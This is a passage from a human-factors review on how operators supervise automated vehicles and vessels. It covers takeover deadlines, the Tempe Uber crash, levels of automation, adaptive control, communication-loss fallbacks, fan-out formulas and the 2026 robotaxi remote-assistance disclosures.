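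A designer who used any of these averages as the deadline would give many operators too little time. Suppose supervisors take 27 seconds on average, with a median of 22 seconds, and their times follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for response times, with a long tail of slow ones). About 37% of takeovers will then take longer than 27 seconds, one in 20 will take longer than 63 seconds, and one in 100 longer than about 97. For 99% of takeovers to finish in time, the designer would have to allow more than three times the average.

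The true tail of response times could be even longer, because an average usually leaves out people who never responded. Slow takeovers also tend to happen in the complicated situations where time is shortest. Designers should therefore measure the slowest responses in the hardest situations they expect operators to handle, and test people who have been doing something else.

Some operators will miss even a generous deadline, so the system needs a safe response for when nobody answers. A road vehicle usually slows down, pulls over or stops. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of cases in which these responses caused problems. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the traffic lanes of one neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2026, a stopped vehicle reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal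 shooting. Designers therefore cannot assume that a stopped vehicle is safe, although these incidents do not show how often stopping causes problems.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was active, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

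The timeline below combines Smart Cities Dive's summary of the NTSB's findings with details from *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article. The distances assume a constant 40 miles an hour.

| Time before impact | Event | Distance from impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian, then repeatedly changes its classification of her | 100 m |
| 1.5 seconds | It plans to swerve round her, treating her as stationary | 27 m |
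| 1.2 seconds | It recognises that a collision is imminent | 21 m |
| 0.2 seconds | It alerts the operator | 4 m |

The design did not account for jaywalkers, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it reset its tracking of her, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Only the operator could have made an emergency stop, but the operator was watching a video on a mobile device, Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had cut back to one operator per car less than five months earlier.

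Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert at first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have given an attentive driver time to brake, but may well have been too late for someone absorbed in a video. The car's safety therefore depended on continuous passive monitoring, which people do badly. The FAA's 20-minute limit on pure monitoring would not have helped, because the crash came after about 19 minutes.

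An earlier alert would also have needed a different trigger, such as the software repeatedly changing its classification of an object. But if this often happened with harmless objects, the operator would have received many false alarms and might have learned to ignore the alerts. Improving the software may have helped more than an earlier alert. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the revised version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

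### Warning that capability is degrading

Some problems develop slowly enough for the system to involve the operator before it reaches its limits. The FAA chapter recommends basing early warnings on how long the user will need to adjust to the extra work. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg) proposes a more detailed method, in which the system consults the operator at a suitable moment and in terms that match the operator's work.

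Their example comes from air traffic control. Two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would take it closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow, and the software cannot arrange an exception with that sector's controller. It therefore asks its own controller whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than usual, and reports that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. She only has to decide whether to seek permission. If the software asked her whether to turn the aircraft left or right, she would have to study the whole conflict. If she does not answer, the software turns the aircraft left, and the only drawback is a longer flight.

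To time its question, the software first works out when it must have the controller's answer. It then subtracts a fixed minimum time for her to think, which gives the latest moment for asking. The controller can adjust how early the software may ask. Between the earliest and latest moments, the software uses information such as eye tracking and her activity on the system to find a time when she is not too busy. If it finds none, it carries out the second-best solution without asking.

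Asking earlier gives the supervisor more time but produces more questions, some about problems that would have disappeared anyway. Suppose three problems per shift in the example fleet really need the supervisor. With two minutes' notice, the software might raise four questions, one of them unnecessary. With ten minutes' notice, it might raise 15, because 12 of the problems it predicts will clear up by themselves. The supervisor would gain eight minutes on each of the three real problems but face 11 more interruptions. That is worthwhile on a quiet shift, but not if several vessels send questions at once.

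Nylin and colleagues intend the method only for non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems. They demonstrated it with one scripted case in a simulator and did not test it with controllers, so they have not shown that it reduces workload or improves decisions. Withholding a question is also risky if the software misjudges how busy the operator is. The fleet display should list any withheld questions so that the supervisor can review them when she has time.

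Nylin and colleagues also expect that operators would no longer need to monitor the automation continuously, because it would alert them when their input was needed. This can work only for limits the software can detect. The Royal Majesty's autopilot never detected that its positions were wrong, and Uber's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so neither could have alerted anyone in time.

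## Dividing control between operator and system

Software may not detect its own limits in time to request help, so designers have to decide in advance what it may do without consulting the operator and what it does if a request gets no response.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the form that researchers now usually quote, the computer:

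1. offers no help
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. suggests one
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves
6. gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts
7. acts, then informs the person
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked
9. acts, and informs the person only if it decides to
10. decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale mainly concerns decisions, but a machine can also take over the work that comes before and after a decision. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *What to Automate* (2013) explains that the type of automation is the kind of mental work it supports, and the level is how person and machine divide control.

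When vessel 4 meets the ferry, its receiver picks up the ferry's position (gathering), its software calculates the closest approach (analysing) and chooses to slow to 4 knots (deciding), and its controller reduces thruster power (acting). Each stage can have its own level of automation. The fleet's designers could automate everything except the decision, or let the supervisor both decide and steer by hand.

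The table puts the decision about the ferry at three levels.

| Level | What vessel 4 does | Controls the supervisor needs | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, approval | Proposes slowing down and waits | Approve, reject, choose another manoeuvre | It keeps its course and speed |
| 6, veto | Announces that it will slow down in 60 seconds | Veto, ask for more time, choose another manoeuvre | It slows down |
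| 7, act and inform | Slows down and reports it | Cancel or change a manoeuvre already under way | It completes the manoeuvre |

The last column matters at least as much as the others. Suppose the vessel proposes 1,000 manoeuvres, 990 of them correct, and the supervisor responds in time to 95% of all the proposals. Assume also that she never rejects a correct one, and that she replaces 80% of the wrong ones she looks at under level 5 but only 40% under level 6, where nothing requires her to look closely.

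Level 6 then produces about six wrong manoeuvres. Level 5 produces about two, but in 50 encounters nobody answers and the vessel carries on towards another ship, which is far worse. If the vessel stopped safely when nobody answered, level 5 would be safer but would cause 50 unnecessary stops. Designers therefore have to choose the level and the fallback together.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

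The argument for keeping the supervisor involved in decisions is that choosing an action makes her work out what is going on. To pick a manoeuvre, she has to look at the ferry's course and the room around it, but she can read a report that vessel 4 has slowed down without looking at either. If she has only read the report and the software then fails, she starts out knowing less about the situation. On this argument, automation that gathers and analyses information reduces her awareness only a little. Automation that decides and acts improves performance in routine operation but worsens recovery when it fails, which Wickens calls the lumberjack effect.

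The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much was automated, counting both higher levels and later stages as more automation. They also ranked the results, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse performance.

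As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (average +0.51), but performance tended to worsen when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (average −0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), as did self-rated workload, though less consistently (−0.24).

The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that operators should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters. But the −0.90 is uncertain, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size, and 14 of the 18 experiments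 used students.

A single experiment on weapon release, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), points the same way. In one condition, a computer located and identified the target and the pilot made the final decision to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. Tracking errors were highest when pilots did everything by hand, so the results favour sharing the task over full manual control.

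The strongest challenge comes from Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The researchers, who also ran the nuclear plant experiments on transparency, had licensed crews test the plant's pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system, in a manual version and at three higher degrees of automation. During the scenarios a relief valve stuck open, and the crews had to deal with it. Their awareness rose with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear.

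Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The most important is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A working aid could well help a crew cope with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice.

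Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference and that the study did not measure routine performance. They also argued that it gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings, which did suggest that operators felt further out of the loop with more automation.

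Jamieson and Skraaning answered the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios. This raised the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, to 0.94. They still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Endsley, who otherwise largely sides with Wickens, accepts the stuck valve as a realistic failure but objects that a valve stuck in every scenario, so the crews probably expected it after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that crews still varied a good deal in whether and when they found the remedy.

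The disagreement about the valve matters for the example fleet because the supervisor faces both kinds of failure. If a thruster weakens while the navigation software works properly, she is in roughly the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may leave her freer to deal with it. If the software misjudges the ferry, she is in the position the meta-analysis describes. A test with only one of these failures could make the same design look safe or dangerous, depending on which failure it included.

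There is little evidence from people supervising several vehicles at once. The meta-analysis includes an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell (2007) on supervising several uncrewed aircraft, but Endsley notes that it had only three participants at each level of automation. Performance was worse with high automation, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex system from its level of automation, because such systems behave unpredictably. Their view seems too pessimistic to justify ignoring the laboratory results, but it is a good reason not to use numbers from the meta-analysis in a safety case. The National Academies committee found that intermediate levels of automation, the usual compromise, improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop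 problem.

### Are levels the right thing to design?

Some researchers object to levels of autonomy even as a way of describing the choice. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observe in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that supervisory control, adaptive automation and several other approaches rely on these levels to decide which tasks go to the machine. Moving a task from a person to a machine creates new work, because somebody has to follow what the machine is doing and correct it. Critics say that levels overlook this by treating people and machines as interchangeable parts. David Kaber lists further complaints in a paper summarised in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

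Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich propose interdependence analysis instead. For each step of a job, the designer works out which person or machine could do it, which others could help, and what they would need from each other. These needs fall into three categories.

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and knows. The supervisor can see that vessel 4 has detected the ferry.
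- Predictability: each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. She knows that the vessel will slow down at 14:06.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does. She can tell the vessel to turn and pass behind the ferry instead.

A level of automation does not cover everything directability requires. Level 6 requires a veto, but a supervisor who vetoes a bad manoeuvre still has a ferry approaching and needs a way to propose a better one. The level also does not account for information she has that the vessel may lack, such as that this ferry always turns into harbour at the next buoy. An analysis of what the supervisor and the vessel could each contribute would probably identify this gap and lead to a control for entering the expected turn.

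Endsley and Kaber both defended levels of automation in 2018. According to the National Academies, they argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by specifying how a person and a machine can share a function. Levels also let researchers systematically compare the effects of automation on awareness, workload and performance. A system can change level while it operates. And every designer has to choose how much authority to give the machine, whether or not the options are called levels.

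Endsley's last point is hard to rebut. A display could make vessel 4 perfectly observable, predictable and directable without settling whether the vessel slows down when the supervisor says nothing. A project therefore needs both approaches. It can use interdependence analysis to find out what information and controls each step needs, and a level of automation to specify what the system does when the supervisor gives no instruction. Experimenters have compared levels for decades, with disputed results, whereas the committee describes the methods for analysing interdependence only as promising.

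### Delegating by named plans

Levels also indicate little about how much an operator has to specify, which the National Academies committee calls the granularity of control. At one extreme the operator steers, and at the other she gives the machine a goal and lets it work out the rest. In between are "plays", named plans that the operator and the machine both know, like those of a sports team.

For the fleet, a play called "cross the lane" might have a vessel wait for a gap in the ferry traffic, cross at right angles and resume its survey on the far side. The supervisor picks the vessel and the crossing point, and could add a limit such as a minimum gap of 15 minutes, while the vessel decides when to cross and how fast. The supervisor gives one command instead of a dozen, and if the vessel reports that it is waiting at step one of "cross the lane", she knows what should come next.

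Parasuraman and colleagues tested this kind of delegation in 2005 by having people direct teams of robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. The committee cites the experiment as evidence that plays are effective even in an unpredictable environment. It also cites Fern and Shively (2009), who found that plays reduced workload, and a 2011 study by Miller and colleagues, who found that the benefit persisted in situations the plays did not fit.

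Lower workload may also reduce awareness. The committee warns that operators who queue up long sequences of tasks may lose track of the situation and become less likely to notice that they need to intervene. It lists the effect of plays on awareness among its open research questions. For "cross the lane", the display should at least show the current step, what the vessel is waiting for and which limits the supervisor set. It should also show when the vessel has departed from the play, because otherwise she would wrongly assume that it was still following the plan.

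### Letting the level change

*What to Automate* attributes many of automation's side effects to designers fixing its type and level in advance. The alternative is to change the level during operation. In adaptable automation the operator changes it, and in adaptive automation the system does.

An adaptive system typically works in a loop, as Vogl and colleagues describe. It records signals such as heart rate, pupil size and task demands, uses them to estimate the operator's workload, and takes over or returns tasks to keep that workload within a target range. The range has a lower limit because an operator with too little to do can lose vigilance.

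In Vogl and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators, letting pilots choose when to hand over a task preserved their comprehension, led them to rely on the automation more appropriately, and reduced the time they spent checking on a task it had already taken over. Forced handovers combined with a transparent display gave the poorest results of the four combinations. The researchers recommend that the automation take over only with the pilot's consent.

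That agrees with a 2021 review by Calhoun, which the National Academies committee cites. The few studies that compared the two approaches generally favoured leaving the choice to the operator, based on workload, performance and preference. The drawback is that an operator can be too busy to delegate when she most needs to.

Jessica Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, in *Teaming with Technology*, is more favourable to adaptive systems. Johnson found that these systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. This does not contradict Calhoun's review, because an adaptive system can do better than one with a fixed level of automation and still do worse than one whose level the operator controls.

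For the fleet, it is reasonable to let the supervisor raise a vessel's level herself and to have the software offer to do so when several requests are waiting. She could accept a prompt such as "Vessels 1 to 3 can handle traffic without approval for 20 minutes. Accept?" with one press. The software should not lower a level without her agreement, since that would give her work without her knowing. Every change of level is also a change of mode, which can cause confusion, so two or three levels are probably enough.

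### In command with seconds to spare

The FAA's rule that automation must not remove the user from command works well when there is time to decide. With twelve minutes until the ferry passes, the supervisor can approve, reject or replace the manoeuvre.

Suppose a kayak appears from behind a moored boat 50 metres ahead of vessel 4. At five knots the vessel will reach it in about 19 seconds, and it needs 40 seconds to stop, so it has to turn at once. Many supervisors would still be working out which vessel was in trouble. If command means approving each action, the vessel would have to wait for the supervisor and would hit the kayak.

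For a similar case, US Air Force fighters already have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, people credit it with saving several lives, although it may also make pilots complacent. The lives saved are strong evidence for letting the system act without approval in this case, because the alternative is a near-certain crash and the manoeuvre is brief. They are much weaker evidence for letting software decide where a vessel should work for the next three hours.

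For emergencies, the supervisor or her employer can decide in advance when a vessel may swerve without approval, how far it may turn and what it does afterwards. This is a weaker form of command, and accident investigators should treat it as such, because the supervisor cannot fairly be blamed for a swerve she had no time to prevent.

Designers also have to decide whether she can override a swerve in progress. Vogl and colleagues cite Neil Armstrong's manual override during the Apollo 11 landing as an example of decisive human intervention. But Armstrong was on board and could see the ground, while the fleet supervisor works from a delayed picture. A "turn left" command that arrives halfway through a right turn could send the vessel back towards the kayak. The vessel could reject steering commands for those few seconds, provided the display shows that they are blocked and when she can steer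 again.

### In command without a link

When the radio link fails, no level of automation that depends on the supervisor's answer can work. She cannot approve, veto or stop anything, which leaves only the instruction she gave the vessel beforehand.

A single fallback instruction for the whole fleet would be simple to remember but often wrong. Holding position is sensible in open water but dangerous in the ferry lane, where a vessel should finish crossing first. If the fault is in the control room's antenna, "return home" could bring all six vessels to the harbour entrance at the same time. The fallback therefore has to depend on where each vessel is, and designers have to check what happens when all six carry it out at once.

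The vessel must first detect that the link has failed. One common method is for each end to send a short message every second and to declare the link lost after a set period of silence, such as ten seconds, in which the vessel covers about 26 metres. But a link can fail in only one direction. If vessel 4 still receives messages from shore while its own never arrive, it will not detect the failure and will carry on as normal, while the supervisor receives nothing and assumes that it has started its fallback. Each message should therefore confirm the last one received from the other side, so that both ends can detect the failure.

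Delayed commands can also be dangerous. Suppose that at 14:00 the supervisor sends "turn right" to avoid the ferry, but the link drops and the command is queued until 14:06. By then the ferry has gone, and the turn may take the vessel towards something else. Commands that depend on the traffic should expire after a few seconds. When the link returns, the vessel should report what it did in the meantime and stay in its fallback mode until the supervisor has seen the report and released the vessel from that mode.

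With these provisions, designers can keep the rule about command in a narrower form that they can test. The narrower rule requires that a person with authority has approved what the vessel will do without contact and can resume control once contact returns.

### Automating only where necessary on a vessel with no crew

Another common rule is to automate only where necessary, so that the operator has enough real work to stay alert and maintain their skills. On a crewed ship, designers can leave a task to people whenever people do it well. They need a different test for a vessel with nobody aboard, because even an excellent operator can't control it during a communications outage.

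For each function, the designer can compare how long harm would take to occur if nobody acted with how long an intervention could take. The intervention time is the longest outage to plan for, plus the time a slow supervisor needs to respond and the time the vessel needs to carry out the command. If harm would occur before the intervention is complete, the vessel must be able to perform the function alone.

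If the fleet plans for 10-minute outages and allows about two and a half minutes for everything else, the vessel must handle any problem that needs a response within about 12.5 minutes. A vessel that turns towards a prohibited area 300 metres away arrives in less than two minutes, so steering clear must be automatic. A thruster that is losing power leaves 20 minutes, so the supervisor can still decide what to do. She also has plenty of time to deal with a vessel that will run out of power in five hours, and choosing the next survey area is not urgent. Longer outages would move more functions to the vessel, and if they lasted an hour, it would have to handle the thruster too.

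Applied this way, the rule allows extensive automation, including of most decisions that the findings of the 2014 meta-analysis favour leaving to people. But a vessel that can avoid traffic alone does not have to do so while the link is good. The supervisor could decide what to do in encounters that leave her ten minutes or more, which would keep her familiar with the vessels' behaviour, and the vessel could handle the rest. Whether this keeps her in practice or only adds interruptions depends on how many such encounters there are, and only a trial with realistic traffic can show which happens.

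### What the display must show about authority

All these arrangements fail if the supervisor is wrong about who is in charge. She may think that vessel 4 is waiting for her approval when it is about to act, or the reverse. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) points out that automation can contribute to an accident while working exactly as designed, because the interface did not make clear what the automation was doing. An example would be a vessel that correctly waits for an answer while it drifts towards a ferry.

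For each vessel, the supervisor needs to be able to find out:

- who can command it now: herself, a colleague, the crew of the boat that recovers it, or nobody
- what it may do without asking, and for how long that permission lasts
- what question is waiting, when the time to answer runs out, and what the vessel will do if nobody answers
- what it will do if the link fails at its present position
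- whether it has received her last command, and whether it is obeying or has refused.

Most of this can stay hidden until it matters, but a pending decision must be visible. "Slow to 4 knots?" is a poor message because the operator cannot tell whether the system will treat silence as yes or no. "Will slow to 4 knots at 14:06 unless you veto" and "Will hold course unless you approve by 14:06" both make this clear. If unanswered questions go to another colleague or an automatic backup, the message should name that recipient, or two people may each assume that the other has replied.

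During an outage, the screen must distinguish confirmed information from assumptions. "Holding position" is misleading if nobody has heard from the vessel. "No contact since 14:09. Should be holding position, not confirmed" is accurate, and it alerts the supervisor that she may need to warn nearby ships by another route. Buttons whose commands cannot reach the vessel should look different from those that still work. A command should be labeled "sent" until the vessel confirms it, since a supervisor who believes she has stopped a vessel will turn her attention to the other five.

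Evaluators can check whether supervisors have understood this by using a SAGAT question that asks what each vessel will do in the next two minutes if nobody intervenes. They should ask it again after cutting the link to one vessel, in which case the correct answer for that vessel is its fallback behavior.

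## How many machines one operator can supervise

A supervisor can say what each vessel will do in the next two minutes only if she has looked at it recently, and with six vessels she may not have had time to check them all.

Researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle from two averages. Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore it. Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise without neglecting any of them for too long. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give this formula:

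> fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each vessel in the example fleet can run for 20 minutes before it needs attention and then takes 4 minutes of the supervisor's time. While one vessel runs unattended, she can deal with five others, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of attention each machine requires. Each vessel takes 4 minutes out of every 24, a sixth of the supervisor's time, so six vessels would leave her no time for a radio call or a meal in a 12-hour shift.

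*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. This suggests a more realistic limit of four vessels, which would keep the supervisor busy for 67% of her shift, while five would keep her busy for 83%.

The formula also treats the machines as identical and independent. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues check whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If vessel 4 is working beside the ferry lane and the operator can leave it for only 12 minutes, six vessels are too many, because the other five need a total of 20 minutes of attention.

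### Adding the time machines spend waiting

A vessel that needs attention may not get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

> fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs attention. If queueing and regaining awareness add 4 minutes per vessel for the fleet supervisor, the fan-out is 20/(4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5, so in practice she can supervise three vessels.

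Cummings and Mitchell tested how waiting time affects operator capacity, using a simulated mission in which one operator supervised four military aircraft. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. That percentage comes from one simulated mission and could be quite different for survey vessels. They present the new formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

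Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long each one ran before it reached its goal or stopped making progress. This gave longer times than they saw in actual use. Operators redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and set short goals because they did not trust the robots with long ones. A manufacturer's claim that a vessel can run alone for 20 minutes therefore does not show that a supervisor will leave it alone for that long.

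Olsen and Wood replace neglect time with activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. They divide this by interaction time, without adding 1. If a survey vessel stops work while the supervisor deals with it, their formula gives 20/4 = 5 vessels. The two answers are compatible because the supervisor can look after six vessels, but only five will be working at any moment.

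Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows, so a test with one vessel would probably overestimate how many a supervisor can manage. A display can also shorten these two parts more easily than the others, for example by ranking requests and summarising what has happened to each vessel.

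### When requests arrive together

The basic formula's limit of six vessels holds only if they need attention exactly four minutes apart. If a GPS fault affects all six at once, the supervisor finishes with the first after 4 minutes and the last after 24. If she must finish with each vessel within 12 minutes, she is too late for three of them, even though the average neglect and interaction times have not changed.

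A fault that affects several machines at once breaks the assumption that the machines are independent. This happened in San Francisco in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time.

Unrelated requests also bunch together. Suppose the vessels need attention at random, and both times follow an exponential distribution (a standard assumption in queueing theory) with the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes. With six vessels, about seven requests in ten arrive while the supervisor is busy, and the average wait is 5.7 minutes. With three, about a third of requests have to wait, and the average wait is 1.5 minutes.

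Waiting time therefore depends on the size of the fleet, so a designer has to recalculate it for each number of vessels. If queueing accounts for 1.5 of the 4 minutes with three vessels, regaining awareness accounts for the other 2.5. A fourth vessel would raise the average queueing time to 2.6 minutes and the total to 5.1. The fan-out would then fall to about 3.2, so one operator could still supervise only three vessels.

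### What robotaxi companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who remotely assist their autonomous vehicles, including how often the vehicles need help. That frequency would let outsiders estimate neglect time, but none of the companies had disclosed it by the end of March, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The total number of interactions is unknown, so these shares do not show whether its vehicles need less help overall.

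Only Waymo said how many operators it uses. Its letter to Markey and its post *Advice, not control* (2026) both report about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time. The fleet has about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 for each agent on duty.

The 70 agents are only those on duty at one time. Keeping one post staffed all week takes 168 hours, or a little over four people working 40 hours each, so Waymo probably employs around 300 agents. If 70 were the whole workforce, only about 17 would be on duty at a time, and each would have some 180 vehicles.

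The figure of 43 vehicles per agent is a rough average, because Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. The 3,000 vehicles presumably include some that are parked or charging, so the number on the road per agent is lower. But the 70 agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, which leaves fewer people for routine requests.

The ratio also doesn't show how much help the vehicles need. Waymo provides more than 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If a request took 30 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, each could handle 84 requests an hour, or about 2.5 per trip. The real number of requests per trip may be far smaller. The same staffing could therefore serve vehicles that request help rarely or on every trip.

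Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding its system's performance, because the vehicle resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That justifies publishing the number of answers alongside the number of requests, but not withholding both.

Tesla was the only company to report that its operators may drive a vehicle remotely. Tesla calls this a last resort, for example to move a vehicle out of a compromising position without waiting for someone to reach it. Operators can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and they cannot then drive it faster than 10. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla says that direct input starts only when the vehicle is stationary. Tesla named its two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but did not say how many operators it has or how often they drive vehicles remotely.

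Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers on delay that Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Remote driving | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Operators' shifts |
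|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140; worst case 500 | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Motional | No | 300 to the operator, 80 back | Not in its letter |
| Nuro | No | 200 | Not in its letter |
| Tesla | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks |
| Waymo | No | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 | Not in its letter |

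Markey's office regards the differences in delay as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Delays this short hardly affect how many vehicles an assistant can handle, because each interaction takes seconds. They could still matter if the scene changes before the assistant's answer arrives.

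The shifts may matter more for capacity, because the formulas do not account for fatigue. Aurora's specialists work as long as the fleet supervisor does. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. If the fleet supervisor took similar breaks, someone else would have to cover her vessels.

In a press release, Senator Edward J. Markey called on the US road safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

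### Why assistance on request allows higher ratios

Interaction time alone could explain the difference between 43 vehicles per person and a limit of three or four vessels. A vessel that runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 20/0.5 + 1 = 41. Waymo says its interactions typically last only seconds, after which the agent returns to a general pool.

Small delays can sharply reduce ratios this high. If the operator needed one extra minute to understand each situation, the fan-out would fall from 41 to about 14. When the interaction already takes 4 minutes, an extra minute reduces the fan-out only from 6 to 5.

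When operators assist vehicles on request, they also do not have to watch those that do not need help. The engineering body SAE's standard definition, quoted by Shi and colleagues, describes remote assistance as a response to events. Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or group of vehicles, and Tesla's agents watch a queue of requests.

If an operator had to look at each machine for 15 seconds every two minutes, six vessels would take up 75% of her time before she had solved any problems. With 43 robotaxis, she would have less than three seconds for each in the same two minutes. Remote driving is even more demanding because a person steering one vehicle cannot safely attend to another.

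The higher ratios also depend on whether a vehicle stays safe while it waits for an operator. If it can pull over safely or continue by itself, a late answer delays its passengers but should not endanger them. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A survey vessel drifting towards a prohibited area needs an answer before it gets there, so its operators need more spare time than the average suggests.

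### Continuous monitoring and management by exception

In continuous monitoring, the operator watches all the machines and decides which one needs attention. In management by exception, software directs the operator to machines that have a problem or a question. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) identify both as established ways of supervising robots in *Attune*, but they did not compare the two. Their experiment shows what people look at when they have to choose for themselves.

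Zhou and colleagues had twelve novices each watch eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working indoors, with three camera views per robot, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The participants divided their attention unevenly among the six views. Relative to how much of the session each activity took up, they switched their gaze to a robot more often when it was making precise handling movements or purposeful actions, and less often when it was driving around or standing idle.

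One participant said they were bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to discover a new object. If fleet supervisors behave similarly, they may watch a vessel lowering its survey gear and overlook one that has stopped for no obvious reason. Software can easily flag a vessel that has made no progress for two minutes.

The experiment is only weak evidence about real control rooms. Participants had no responsibility for the robots and could not intervene. They also had to speak to the robots, which may have affected where they looked. With only two robots, they had less reason to skip one than a supervisor of six vessels would have.

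Management by exception misses problems that the software does not detect, and false alarms use up the time it is meant to save. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the approach should have reduced queueing, but loss of situation awareness alone still lowered predicted capacity by 36%.

### Giving operators enough context

Critics of exception displays object that an operator who sees a vehicle only when it needs help does not know what led to the problem. Crandall and colleagues include this in their account of interaction time. The machine's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what is happening, so she has to turn to it before its performance reaches the limit.

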